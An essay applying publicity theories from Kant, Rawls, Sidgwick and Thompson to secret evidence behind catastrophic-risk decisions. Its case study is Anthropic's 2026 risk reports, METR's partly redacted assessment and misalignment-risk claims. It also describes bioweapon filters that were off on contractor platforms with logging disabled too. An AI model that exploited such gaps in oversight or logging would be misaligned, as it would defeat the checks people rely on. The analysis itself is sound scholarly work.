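# Secret and Proprietary Evidence as Grounds for Imposing Catastrophic Risk

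## What a risk decision rests on and which parts of it can be secret

Governments and companies sometimes make decisions that expose everyone to a small chance of catastrophe, and defend them with evidence that they cannot or will not show. The evidence may be an intelligence file, a trade secret, or test results that nobody outside the laboratory has read. *Withheld evidence* here means any evidence that a decision rests on but that the people exposed to the decision's risks cannot see. It raises a problem in political philosophy, because a long tradition holds that anyone who exercises power over others owes them reasons they can examine. The problem is familiar from war and nuclear weapons, and now arises in artificial intelligence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025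 after they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It adds that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a recent example. In a risk report, a developer states how dangerous it judges its models to be and on what grounds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It kept its models in use. In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after its staff had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's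 internal data. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But before publication, Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal, METR wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

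### Five layers of a justification

To say that Anthropic's reasons were secret would be too crude, since a good part of them was public. A justification for taking a risk has five layers:

1. The *decision* is the act itself, such as releasing a model, going to war or putting a chemical on the market.
2. The *rule* is the standard that the decision-maker applies, for instance a ceiling on acceptable risk.
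3. The *risk estimate* is a judgment of how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be.
4. The *method* is the route from evidence to estimate: the tests, the assumptions about how harm could come about, the chain of reasoning.
5. The *underlying evidence* is the raw material, such as test scores, incident records, intercepted messages and interviews.

A decision-maker can publish any one of these parts and withhold any other. Even the decision can be secret, because a developer can train a model and use it internally without releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models from METR's assessment, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026, and the speed-up in its research came from models of this kind.

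Rules are often public, and AI developers have published theirs at length. Anthropic applies what it calls a "societal cost-benefit test", according to an item on the investment platform Webull, and also sets thresholds for particular dangers. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic thinks its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Because both wordings are public, an outsider can notice the change and object to it without seeing any test results, but cannot prevent it. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy works mainly on trust because the company can change it at any time. A rule can also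 be secret while the estimate is public. For example, a company might announce a risk of one in ten thousand but never disclose how high the risk would have to be for it to stop.

A company can publish an estimate but keep its uncertainty about that estimate secret. The public version of Anthropic's August report described AI's speed-up of the company's research as significant but short of a doubling. The speed-up matters because it governs how soon more dangerous models arrive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this description with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The public version left out this uncertainty. METR, which read both versions, judged that the public one "overall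 understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat).

Anthropic set out its case on misalignment as eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anyone can judge whether those claims, if true, would support the conclusion, but readers need the evidence to judge whether they are true. Intelligence services, by contrast, tend to publish a conclusion while keeping secret how they reached it.

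Evidence can be secret to different degrees. Anthropic listed one entry in the contents of its February 2026 risk report only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers knew the appendix existed. Public authorities sometimes go further and refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. This reply is known in American law as a Glomar response and is one of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). Evidence can also be partly disclosed. Anthropic had one of its own models write a critique of the August report, and one criticism was that an incident redacted in full could have been described in abstracted form. Anthropic called that criticism fair.

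In its November review, METR accepted Anthropic's estimate that the risk was low but disagreed about how the company's rule applied, thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It drew on a private version of the report and other non-public data for both judgments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared the assessment with Anthropic's published policy and said it looked as if the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed by November. Outsiders can follow this dispute because the rule is public, but they cannot settle it without the non-public evidence.

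### Three kinds of withheld evidence

Withheld evidence also differs in who gains from the secrecy and who has the power to end it.

Information is *classified* when a government legally restricts its disclosure for national security reasons. The restriction is meant to benefit the whole population, but it also benefits officials when it spares them awkward questions. Only the government can lift it, so a company that wants to publish classified test results it holds could commit a crime by doing so.

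*Proprietary* evidence belongs to a company. The central example is the trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner benefits from the secrecy and can end it. When a developer says that it "cannot" publish such evidence, it usually means that it would lose too much by publishing.

Disclosure can harm others besides the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons for the redactions to METR's assessment: the material was commercially sensitive, and it risked giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second reason appeals to a *disclosure hazard*, the harm that publishing a piece of evidence would itself do. If this reason is sound, everybody gains from the secrecy. But Anthropic judged both reasons itself, in the month it planned to sell shares to the public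 for the first time, and no outsider can tell which reason explains which redaction. Contracts determine who can redact. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an earlier review of another part of the August report, for which Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing. In November Anthropic again had the right to redact and used it heavily, while METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

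The remaining evidence is *merely unpublished*. No law restricts it and no competitor would pay for it. The holder could publish it with little work but has not, to save effort or avoid embarrassment. After a series of security incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period the runs covered and whether the three known incidents were the only ones. Some of these questions seem to concern merely unpublished evidence, though Anthropic may have had a commercial or security reason for not fully answering some of them. Unless a holder states its reason, outsiders cannot tell which kind of secrecy they are dealing with.

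### "Safe enough" and "safer than standing aside"

Withheld evidence may support the claim that the activity is safe enough, or the different claim that holding back would be more dangerous, usually because somebody less careful would act instead. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe if the decision-maker goes ahead, *q* the probability if it holds back, and *t* the highest probability that the people exposed should have to tolerate. The first claim is that *p* is no greater than *t*, and the second is that *p* is less than *q*.

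Neither implies the other. Suppose the ceiling, *t*, is 1 per cent. A project with *p* at 5 per cent and *q* at 8 per cent is far above the ceiling, yet it lowers the total danger. If *p* is 0.5 per cent and *q* is 0.1 per cent, the project stays under the ceiling but makes the world more dangerous.

Anthropic makes both claims. In its risk reports it argues mainly for the first, although thezvi observed that the reports should also record cases in which a model poses a risk in absolute terms but adds little to the risk from other developers' models. It makes the second claim when it explains why it competes at all. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that the company presented its share offering to investors as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list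 of the company's statements, which includes the remark "you can't do safety from second place".

The two claims need different evidence. A developer can estimate *p* largely from tests on its own models. To estimate *q*, it has to know what rivals can do, what they intend, and how they would respond if it stopped, and other people hold much of that information. A decision-maker who publishes excellent evidence for the first claim has therefore shown nothing about the second. The second claim can also excuse almost any *p* if *q* is high enough, so it matters which claim the secret evidence is meant to support.

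### Public justification and risks to everyone

*Public justification* means giving those who are subject to a decision reasons that they can examine and could accept. Immanuel Kant and John Rawls gave the idea its best-known philosophical forms, but it is also an ordinary expectation. When an authority refuses a citizen a document, the citizen expects to be told the reason, such as privacy, trade secrets or state security. Because the reasons need only be ones that people could accept, a public justification can leave many people unpersuaded, and nobody has a veto. Withholding evidence threatens the other requirement, that people can examine the reasons. Someone who is told only that good reasons exist has nothing to weigh except the character of whoever gave that assurance.

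This demand applies to private companies as well as states, though one might object that states coerce people, while a company owes the public only obedience to the law. We do not ask drivers to justify every journey, because they impose similar risks on one another, benefit in similar ways, and carry insurance. A company that exposes the whole world to a chance of catastrophe has a kind of power that few governments have had, over people who never chose it as a supplier and cannot vote it out. Anthropic accepts that it owes the public more than obedience to the law. In the foreword to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work" and that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith.

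The demand is heavier for a risk to everyone because nobody can opt out and nobody can count on compensation afterwards. A patient can refuse an experimental drug and a family can, at some expense, move away from a chemical plant, but nobody can move away from a global catastrophe. Much of ordinary risk law relies on payment after the event, and a large enough disaster may leave no claimant, no court and no solvent defendant. Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic gave its investors 93 pages of risk factors, in a filing that mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Unlike bystanders, investors who dislike those risks can decline to buy, and those who buy expect a return for bearing them.

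A low probability does not remove the demand either. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to eight million expected deaths, so people are entitled to an explanation of what "low" means.

### A justified belief and a justified decision

The holder of the evidence can have good grounds for believing its estimate without having justified its decision to the people exposed to the risk. Suppose a judge happened to see a burglary from her window. She has excellent grounds for believing that the accused did it, but she is not allowed to convict him on what she saw, because the accused could not test it and the court could not review it.

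The November case is similar. METR saw the non-public data and agreed that the risk had been low, which is some reason to think that Anthropic's belief was well founded. The public still has to rely on assurances, though now from METR as well as Anthropic. This is a real improvement, since METR takes no payment for its work, but readers can still trust the conclusion only conditionally. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the August document somewhat reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

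A report can fail to support a claim about risk even if the claim is true. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in May 2026, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The risk may still have been very low. The holder of the evidence can also be wrong, however much it knows. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Its filters against biological weapons work had been off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models, and the February report had not considered those platforms. Fuller publication would not have exposed the gap, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging.

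People who hold the evidence tend to mistake their own confidence for an answer to both questions, and critics tend to mistake a refusal to publish for proof that the estimate is false. The premise here is that the second question matters as well as the first, because those who impose a catastrophic risk owe the people exposed to it a public justification. Someone who cares only about outcomes might say that only the first question matters, since explaining a risk well does not make it smaller. If a public justification is owed, the open question is how much of it can be given while some of the five layers stay secret.

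## Whether a decision resting on secret evidence can pass a publicity test

A *publicity condition* requires that the grounds of a decision be public, or at least able to withstand publication. Someone who keeps the grounds secret has to rely on the second, weaker version and claim that people would have no good objection if they saw everything. Immanuel Kant gave the classic statement of this version, and John Rawls later required considerably more.

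### Kant's test

Kant's publicity test, set out in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim is the policy on which someone acts, such as "break a treaty whenever that suits us". Kant thought that some policies can succeed only in secret, because everyone would oppose them if they knew about them. In his view, only a policy's injustice could explain this "necessary and universal opposition" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

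Kant's test is hypothetical. The decision-maker imagines announcing a policy and works out how a rational public would respond, so a policy can pass while it remains secret. The test is also negative, in that it can show that a policy is unjust but not that it is just. It applies only to the maxim, so the agent's real motives may stay private, and the particular action may be one that nobody could announce beforehand. The same must hold for the facts on which the action rests, so of the five layers of a justification, the test applies to the rule but not to the underlying evidence.

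An imagined publicity test suits an official who holds secret evidence, because he runs it in private and decides for himself how the public would respond. The legal philosopher David Luban opens *The Publicity Principle* (1996) with Kant's call to have the courage to use one's own understanding. Luban observes that political leaders have usually wanted their subjects to submit to the guidance of authorities instead, either because the authorities are wiser or because order requires everyone to agree. He therefore puts little faith in imagined publicity. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he argues that the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that they will actually have to.

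### How the wording decides the result

Take the maxim "impose a catastrophic risk when our undisclosed evidence supports it". Whether it passes depends on how much detail goes into it. Here are three versions:

1. "Release this model next month, because in our tests it gave wrong instructions at these four steps in making a pathogen."
2. "Impose a catastrophic risk on everyone whenever evidence that we will not disclose supports it."
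3. "Take risks only on good evidence, and keep back only what would do harm if people knew it."

Nobody could safely announce the detailed version, because an attacker could learn from it which four steps to check against another source. The vaguest version would be safe to publish, and no rational public would oppose it, since it rules out almost nothing that a decision-maker might want to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a police raid. If a state's maxim for an operation against a local mafia includes the date, publishing it ruins the plan, because every mafioso will hide that day. Yet hardly anyone would call the raid unjust, and a broader maxim, that the police may raid criminals without warning when they have lawful grounds, passes easily. Luban drew the general lesson that the more specific the wording, the greater the risk that publicity would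 defeat the policy's purpose. Kant gave no rule for choosing how specific a maxim should be, so his test is too strict when the wording is detailed and too lenient when it is vague.

A determined decision-maker can get a deceptive policy past a publicity test by describing it in more general terms. Suppose the true aim of the courts were peace, but people accepted verdicts only because they believed the aim was justice. The policy "let people think, wrongly, that we pursue justice" would fail once published. The encyclopedia rewords it as a policy of letting people mistake one legitimate goal for another whenever the mistake best serves the real goal. This version involves the same deception, but it would still work if announced.

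One way to set the level of detail is to consider the maxim's purpose. It should be detailed enough for people to tell what it permits and forbids, but it can omit facts whose publication would itself do the damage. By that standard, the first version contains too much and the third too little, so the second is the one to test.

A powerful actor could probably announce a policy of imposing risk on the basis of secret evidence without defeating the policy's purpose, because the people who object cannot stop it. Kant's own examples depend on power in the same way. He argued that a people could never announce a policy of rebelling against bad rulers, because a ruler subject to that condition would not really be sovereign. But a ruler with irresistible power can proclaim that he will execute rebels, since he loses nothing by saying so. Kant conceded that whoever holds decisive power need not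 hide his maxims, which is why he refused to infer that a publishable maxim is just. The concession also means that the same policy could fail the test for a small laboratory that depends on public goodwill and pass it for a company that nobody can restrain, though the injustice of a policy can hardly depend on how powerful the actor is.

It is better to ask what a rational public would accept than what a real one could prevent. The test then depends on how much this imagined public knows. If it has read the secret file, the test reduces to whether the evidence is good, and only the holder of the file can answer that. Kant said that the opposition must be foreseeable *a priori*, which suggests that the public judges from the maxim alone. Rational people who knew only the second version would have reason to refuse it, because it sets no limit on the risk, provides no check on the evidence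 and offers no way to discover a mistake.

They might accept an amended version. The encyclopedia offers one for the Glomar response, in which an authority refuses even to confirm that a document exists. According to the encyclopedia, a rational public would have no reason to reject this practice as long as people have openly debated the legitimate grounds for refusal and procedural checks are in place. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls open debate about what may stay secret, and why, *second-order publicity*. The unamended maxim of imposing catastrophic risks on the basis of undisclosed evidence therefore fails Kant's test, but a version with a ceiling, checks and agreed grounds for secrecy could pass.

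### Whose resistance counts

It is still unclear why self-defeat should be evidence of injustice. Kant offered no proof and compared his principle to an axiom. Luban suggested a repair, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers sound: self-defeat shows injustice only if the resistance that publicity would provoke rests, at least in part, on good moral grounds. Publicity would defeat a just raid on the mafia, but the mafia has no such grounds for escaping arrest. In one of Kant's cases, a large state wants to annex a small one whose territory divides the large state's own. Self-defeat does show injustice here, because small states would be right to band together against the policy if it were announced.

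The repaired test also distinguishes between reasons for withholding evidence about catastrophic risk. Someone who would use a test report to build a weapon has no moral claim to read it, so a developer's need to hide it from him is not evidence of injustice. But if a company conceals how much risk it is prepared to take because the people who might die would try to stop it, those people have excellent grounds for resisting, and the concealment is a sign of injustice.

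In practice, the two audiences read the same document. A passage that would help an attacker may also be the one a citizen needs to recognize that the estimate is weak, and Luban's repair does not determine whether to publish it. The repair does imply that a decision-maker should say whom each omission is meant to hide information from. Anthropic did not do this for its redactions to METR's assessment.

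If publicity would defeat a policy only because people prefer simple or undemanding rules, that has little bearing on whether the policy is just. A government might say that voters would panic at a risk of one in ten thousand because they misread small probabilities. Sometimes that will be true, but a government would also say it if voters had understood the figure and found it too high, and the official who decides which has happened is judging his own critics.

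The example of Kant's that is closest to catastrophic risk shows a further limit of the publicity test. Several small states fear a neighbour that is growing formidable, and they consider attacking it together before it can attack them. Kant thought this policy unjust because announcing it would only bring the neighbour's attack on sooner. Under Luban's repair of the test, we have to ask whether the neighbour would resist on good moral grounds, which it would only if it had no plans for conquest. The small states' intelligence services claim to know its intentions from secret evidence, so outsiders cannot apply the repaired test without that evidence.

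Kant hoped that publicity would reveal injustice almost mechanically, "as if by an experiment" of reason. Luban's repair gives up some of that hope, because we need to know which objections are morally good before the test yields a result. The test becomes more of a way to find the right question, which is whether the people kept in ignorance would be entitled to object. It is still useful to put that question to anybody who holds a secret file.

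### Sidgwick's case for acting covertly

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick denied that every right policy could survive publication. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by their effect on everyone's happiness, and in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued that it may be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". Some acts do good only while they are rare, and they may stay rare only while people believe they are forbidden. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. Critics use the name "Government House utilitarianism" for the view that only an enlightened few should apply utilitarian principles. Luban thought that Sidgwick went further, to a "conspiratorial" kind in which the few also hide that they are hiding anything.

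Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. Either would be a disaster if everyone practised it. We can still openly permit anyone to stay celibate, because natural inclination will keep the number small whatever the moral rule. But lying is kept in check by the moral sentiment against it, which would decay if people thought they were allowed to lie whenever they liked. A prudent utilitarian will therefore lie on occasion and continue to condemn lies in public.

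A defender of secret risk-taking could borrow this argument. Suppose a very careful developer has strong private evidence that one dangerous project will do more good than harm. If it announced that private evidence can justify a risk to everybody, less careful developers would claim the same permission. On Sidgwick's reasoning, the careful developer should go ahead while still saying in public that nobody may take such risks. The argument has force wherever restraint depends on a shared belief that some acts are forbidden.

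The argument for a secret exception fails when many people in similar positions reason this way. Sidgwick himself allowed that among enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify telling a lie while admitting that others in the same position should not, because they would have no reason to expect the others to act differently. Rival developers are in much the same position, since each has private test results and a flattering view of its own care. If one can conclude that its case is the exception, so can the rest, and the practice stops being rare even if nobody announces it.

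Luban questions the assumption that the few know best. Even if the public is as foolish as the defender of secrecy believes, that is an argument for leaving decisions to leaders only if leaders are less foolish. The wise are few and so are leaders, but "it hardly follows that the leaders are wise". Luban argues that we should look at how leaders actually get their positions. If the process selects them without regard to wisdom, or favours the unwise, then the public's ignorance is no reason to leave decisions to them.

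Secret evidence complicates this reply because a leader who has read the file knows something the public does not. The file may help the leader estimate how probable a catastrophe is, but it cannot show what probability people should have to put up with, and no intelligence officer or test engineer has special knowledge of that. Even the leader's advantage in information is less secure than it looks, as Anthropic's oversight about its own biological weapons filters showed.

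John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian like Sidgwick, thought that publicity does good even when the public is a poor judge. In an 1861 argument for open voting, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that merely having to account for one's conduct is a strong inducement to act in a way one can decently account for. This requirement forces people to work out before they act what they will say afterwards. On this view, a developer that must explain itself to laymen will probably do better work than one that need not, however little the laymen contribute.

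### Rawls's three levels of publicity

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) set a publicity standard that covers the evidence behind a rule as well as the rule itself. He distinguished three levels at which a society's principles of justice can be public. At the first, citizens accept the same principles, know that others do too, and can recognise that their main institutions satisfy those principles. At the second, they broadly agree on the general beliefs that support the principles, such as beliefs about human nature and how institutions work. They agree because shared methods of inquiry support these beliefs, by which Rawls meant common sense and the methods and results of science where these are uncontroversial. At the third, the full justification of the principles is public, or at least available to anyone who wants to follow it. He required only availability because many people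 will not want to pursue the philosophy that far.

A decision that rests on withheld evidence can partly meet the first level if the ceiling on risk is published, since everybody can then know the rule and know that others know it. The second level is harder to meet. Suppose a company claims that filters of a certain design stop novices from getting help with biological weapons. This is a general belief about how a technology behaves, and outsiders would normally check it by reading the data or repeating the experiment. If they can do neither, shared methods do not support the belief in Rawls's sense, even if it is true and the company tested it well, because only the company can use those methods.

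Weithman argues in *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* that influencers undermine the conditions for public deliberation when they feel contempt or indifference toward truth and the methods for attaining it. His example is a commentator who dismissed the lack of supportive clinical trials by joking that scientists want a controlled study on whether the sky is blue. A conscientious holder of secret evidence has no such contempt, and may have run the equivalent of the clinical trial, but can still do similar damage, because citizens who hear only the conclusion are no better able to check it than the commentator's audience was.

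The third level demands only availability, and withheld evidence does not meet even that demand. Few people read the technical appendix to a safety report, but the rest get some protection from the sceptics and specialists who read it and can find its errors. If the developer redacts the appendix, everyone loses that protection, including people who would never have opened the document. Evidence that is public but difficult still provides it. Most of us cannot follow the physics behind a reactor's safety case, but if the case is public, thousands of physicists can, including some who do not work for the operator.

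Rawls intended the three levels for the basic principles of a just society, so a critic may object that applying them to single decisions is absurd. The critic is right about Rawls, and no government could justify every tax inspection down to the third level. But a policy of imposing catastrophic risks whenever undisclosed evidence supports them is a standing rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls expected a public rule to be determinate enough to give clear directions. He also expected people to be able to get the information they need to apply it, and others to be able to verify that they comply. He rejected principles that distribute welfare partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough to apply them. A ceiling on catastrophic risk has the same defect if all the figures are secret, because citizens who know the rule still cannot tell whether anyone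 obeys it.

A rough check on everyone's combined behaviour is enough for some rules. We cannot watch every pedestrian, but we can see whether the streets are full of litter. This does not work for rare catastrophes. A practice with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year has about a 90 per cent chance of going a decade without one, so ten years without a disaster would be little evidence that the risk had stayed below the ceiling.

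Rawls also applied a related ideal, public reason, to the conduct of particular people. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he wrote that judges, legislators, chief executives, other officials and candidates for office meet this ideal partly by explaining to other citizens their reasons for supporting fundamental political positions. Whether the state may expose the whole population to a chance of extinction seems as fundamental as any question in politics. So the ideal applies to such a decision, although the three levels were not designed for single decisions.

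The test is harder to apply to a private company, because Rawls exempted the "background culture", the many associations of civil society that each have their own way of reasoning. A developer could claim this exemption and might succeed on a literal reading. But a church or a university mostly governs people who joined it and can leave, whereas nobody can opt out of the risk that a frontier developer creates. At the very least, officials who permit the project owe citizens their reasons, which they cannot give if the company has withheld the evidence from them too.

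The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against the idea that principles of justice must be publicly checkable. He argued that justice between husband and wife may require a fair division of the housework, even though nobody can measure how bad the husband's back is when he declines to do the washing up. In wartime Britain, people expected each other to do their bit, though they couldn't say exactly how much that was. In such cases we rely on people to make an honest effort. A developer might ask for the same leniency, arguing that its staff are sincere and work hard at safety.

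The encyclopedia sketches a reply on Rawls's behalf. Good faith is enough when people's burdens are much smaller than the benefits, as with the housework, or with the war, where heavy sacrifices brought an enormous reward. As the burdens grow relative to the benefits, it becomes more important that people know what their duties require and whether others are doing theirs. The burdens of a catastrophe could hardly be larger. The developer will answer that the benefits are enormous too, and the encyclopedia says that its reply is incomplete for cases where both are large. But weighing them requires the probability of the catastrophe, and the public has only the developer's word for that figure.

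### Reasons that people can accept only on trust

A decision-maker might publish everything it safely can and, for the rest of its case, rely on the assurance of someone who has seen the evidence that it supports the decision. People may well accept this assurance, but it is less clear that it counts as a public reason.

On the strict answer, a report that secret evidence supports a decision is not a public reason, because people can examine the report but not the evidence. Anyone it persuades is trusting whoever made it. This answer is supported by one of the arguments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in Rawls's work, that citizens have a weighty interest in political autonomy, in being able to understand and freely endorse the justification of whatever constrains them. They cannot understand a justification they have not seen. Taking it on trust comes close to surrendering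 their own understanding to their leaders', which Luban said leaders have always wanted. A more practical argument is that the sentence "the evidence supports it" reads the same whether the file holds a thousand careful experiments or nothing.

The usual objection to requiring public evidence is that we accept nearly everything on trust, including the safety of bridges and vaccines. A defender of the requirement can reply that bridge engineering and vaccine trials have a published literature, so our trust rests on other people's freedom to check. This is a good reply, but it does not cover search warrants, which a judge approves on evidence that neither the suspect nor the public can see at the time. Few people think warrants illegitimate for that reason. The evidence for a warrant may come out later at a trial, but if the decision imposes a catastrophic risk, later disclosure could come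 too late to prevent the harm.

A critic can also deny that political autonomy matters so much. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Joseph Raz, among others, for the complaint that such restraint prevents us from appealing to sound reasons. If a project would make everyone safer, but only secret evidence could prove it, the strict answer leaves that project without a public justification, however many lives it would save. The strict theorist can accept this consequence, much as we accept that a judge may not convict someone based on what she alone saw from her window.

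The permissive answer is that a reason accepted on trust can be public if the grounds for the trust are public. On this view, the decision-maker replaces the claim that the risk is low, which people cannot examine, with the claim that a particular assessor, with a stated level of access, a known record and nothing to gain from the result, examined the evidence and found the risk low. Citizens can dispute each part of that second claim, for example by pointing out that the assessor's access was partial or that the developer chose the assessor. The grounds for trust must at least be such that people could have found them inadequate. If the assessor's credentials are also secret, people have to take those on trust too, and that trust must eventually rest on something public.

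The choice between the answers depends partly on why one values public reasons. The argument from political autonomy supports the strict answer. Rawls's argument from stability, that people are more likely to support institutions they see as just, requires only the permissive one, since well-founded trust can sustain support. His third argument, from civic friendship, supports a position between the two. Rawls compared citizens who maintain just institutions together to members of an orchestra who take pride in a good performance. Players who could not hear one another would miss out on this, and a reliable report that everyone was in tune would only partly make up for it.

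The permissive answer is more defensible because the strict one condemns too many arrangements that people knowingly accept, such as the warrant. But it permits less secrecy than decision-makers might hope. An inspector can vouch for a probability, but not for the claim that everyone else should have to tolerate it. That claim is not a finding of fact, whether it comes from her or from the leaders Luban doubted, so the argument for the ceiling has to be fully public. A decision also fails under both answers if the only ground offered for trust is the decision-maker's assurance of its own good character.

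Kant gives the permissive answer some support. Besides his negative test, he proposed an often-forgotten positive one, under which maxims that *need* publicity to achieve their goal agree with both right and politics. An arrangement for earning trust is a maxim of that kind, because an inspection can't reassure people who don't know about it.

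## When the secrecy itself can be publicly justified

Hiding the evidence used to justify a risk is a separate decision from taking the risk, and it needs its own reasons. Those reasons can often be made public even when the evidence must stay secret. For example, a government can explain why it protects its informants' identities, and people can accept or reject that explanation without learning who the informants are.

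### Thompson's dilemma

Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) starts from a dilemma. Some policies that citizens would approve cannot work if the government discloses them, but citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about. Examples include the police raid on the mafia and a currency devaluation, since publishing the date would give everyone a reason to sell the day before. Thompson's summary, quoted by the legal scholar Mark Chinen in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (2009), is that "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

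Both sides of the dilemma are democratic, since citizens want the policies they support to succeed and also want to control the people who carry them out. The political theorist Rahul Sagar reports in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) that Thompson distrusted Kant's imagined publicity as a way out, because people's basic premises are usually too contestable to settle in imagination.

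Thompson's solution was second-order publicity, in which citizens actually debate the secrecy. He and Amy Gutmann gave a criterion for it in their book *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), which has four steps:

1. The government announces the policy and keeps only its details secret.
2. It admits that it is keeping the details secret.
3. Citizens decide in advance whether the policy is justified.
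4. Citizens review the details after the government has carried the policy out.

Under this criterion, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them, though it would not have to discuss any particular prison. Gutmann and Thompson call a secret *shallow* if citizens know it exists and *deep* if they do not. Military research is usually a shallow secret, since citizens know states do it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a deep secret, and even many of its workers did not know what they were making.

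Gutmann and Thompson argue that the public must debate whether secrecy is necessary, and in what form, rather than take an official's word for it. Thompson conceded that citizens may know too little for their approval to be valid, since someone who approves of a policy in outline may be appalled by what officials do under it.

Glomar responses are a hard case for this solution. They are named after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for related records, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. For this reply to work, an agency must also give it when it has no records, which means sometimes refusing to deny things that are not happening. If it refused to answer only when it had records, every refusal would confirm that they existed.

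A Glomar response therefore fails the second step of the criterion, because it hides whether a secret exists. Second-order publicity is still possible if citizens debate categories of secrets instead of individual secrets. They might allow Glomar responses to requests about named informants and forbid them for requests about deaths in custody. The legislature would put the categories into law, a judge could check in private whether a refusal fell within one, and the agency would have to give a proper answer after a fixed period. A person who received a Glomar response would know which rule the agency had applied, but not whether the record existed.

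The categories have to be narrow. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2014) criticized the US government for giving Glomar responses to requests about drone strikes, the targeted killing of American citizens, torture and mass surveillance. These are whole policies, and citizens cannot debate a policy if the government will not say whether it has one. Similarly, a laboratory could reasonably refuse to confirm that it had tested a model's knowledge of one particular pathogen, but if it refused to confirm that it was running a dangerous project at all, the people exposed to the danger could not debate the project.

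### Who checks the secret-keepers

Sagar objects that the people who keep the secrets also control the information that others need to check them. Nobody can estimate in public how much harm disclosure would do without revealing the secret. Democracies therefore leave the estimate to the executive, the body they wanted to check. Sagar compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

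Giving a reason for secrecy can reveal part of the secret, and the executive also judges that danger. It can therefore answer a demand for reasons with a very general one. For decades American governments refused to publish even the total budget of their intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former CIA director, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, which would soon expose the details. The United States has published the total every year since late 2007 and has still kept most of the details secret.

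Citizens allowed secrecy because they accepted that some information has to stay secret, so they cannot consistently dismiss a claim just because the government will not show the evidence for it. Sagar concludes that a democracy must give citizens either the evidence or good grounds for confidence that officials withheld it fairly, and he doubts that any of the usual institutions can supply such grounds.

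Since 1974, American courts have had the power to examine classified records afresh and decide whether the government must release them, but they rarely overrule a decision to withhold them. A federal appeals court wrote in 2003 that it had "found it unwise to undertake searching judicial review". The Supreme Court had earlier reasoned that the director of the CIA knows "the whole picture" and judges do not. Judges who defer for that reason mostly check whether officials followed the right procedure and seldom check whether disclosure would do harm.

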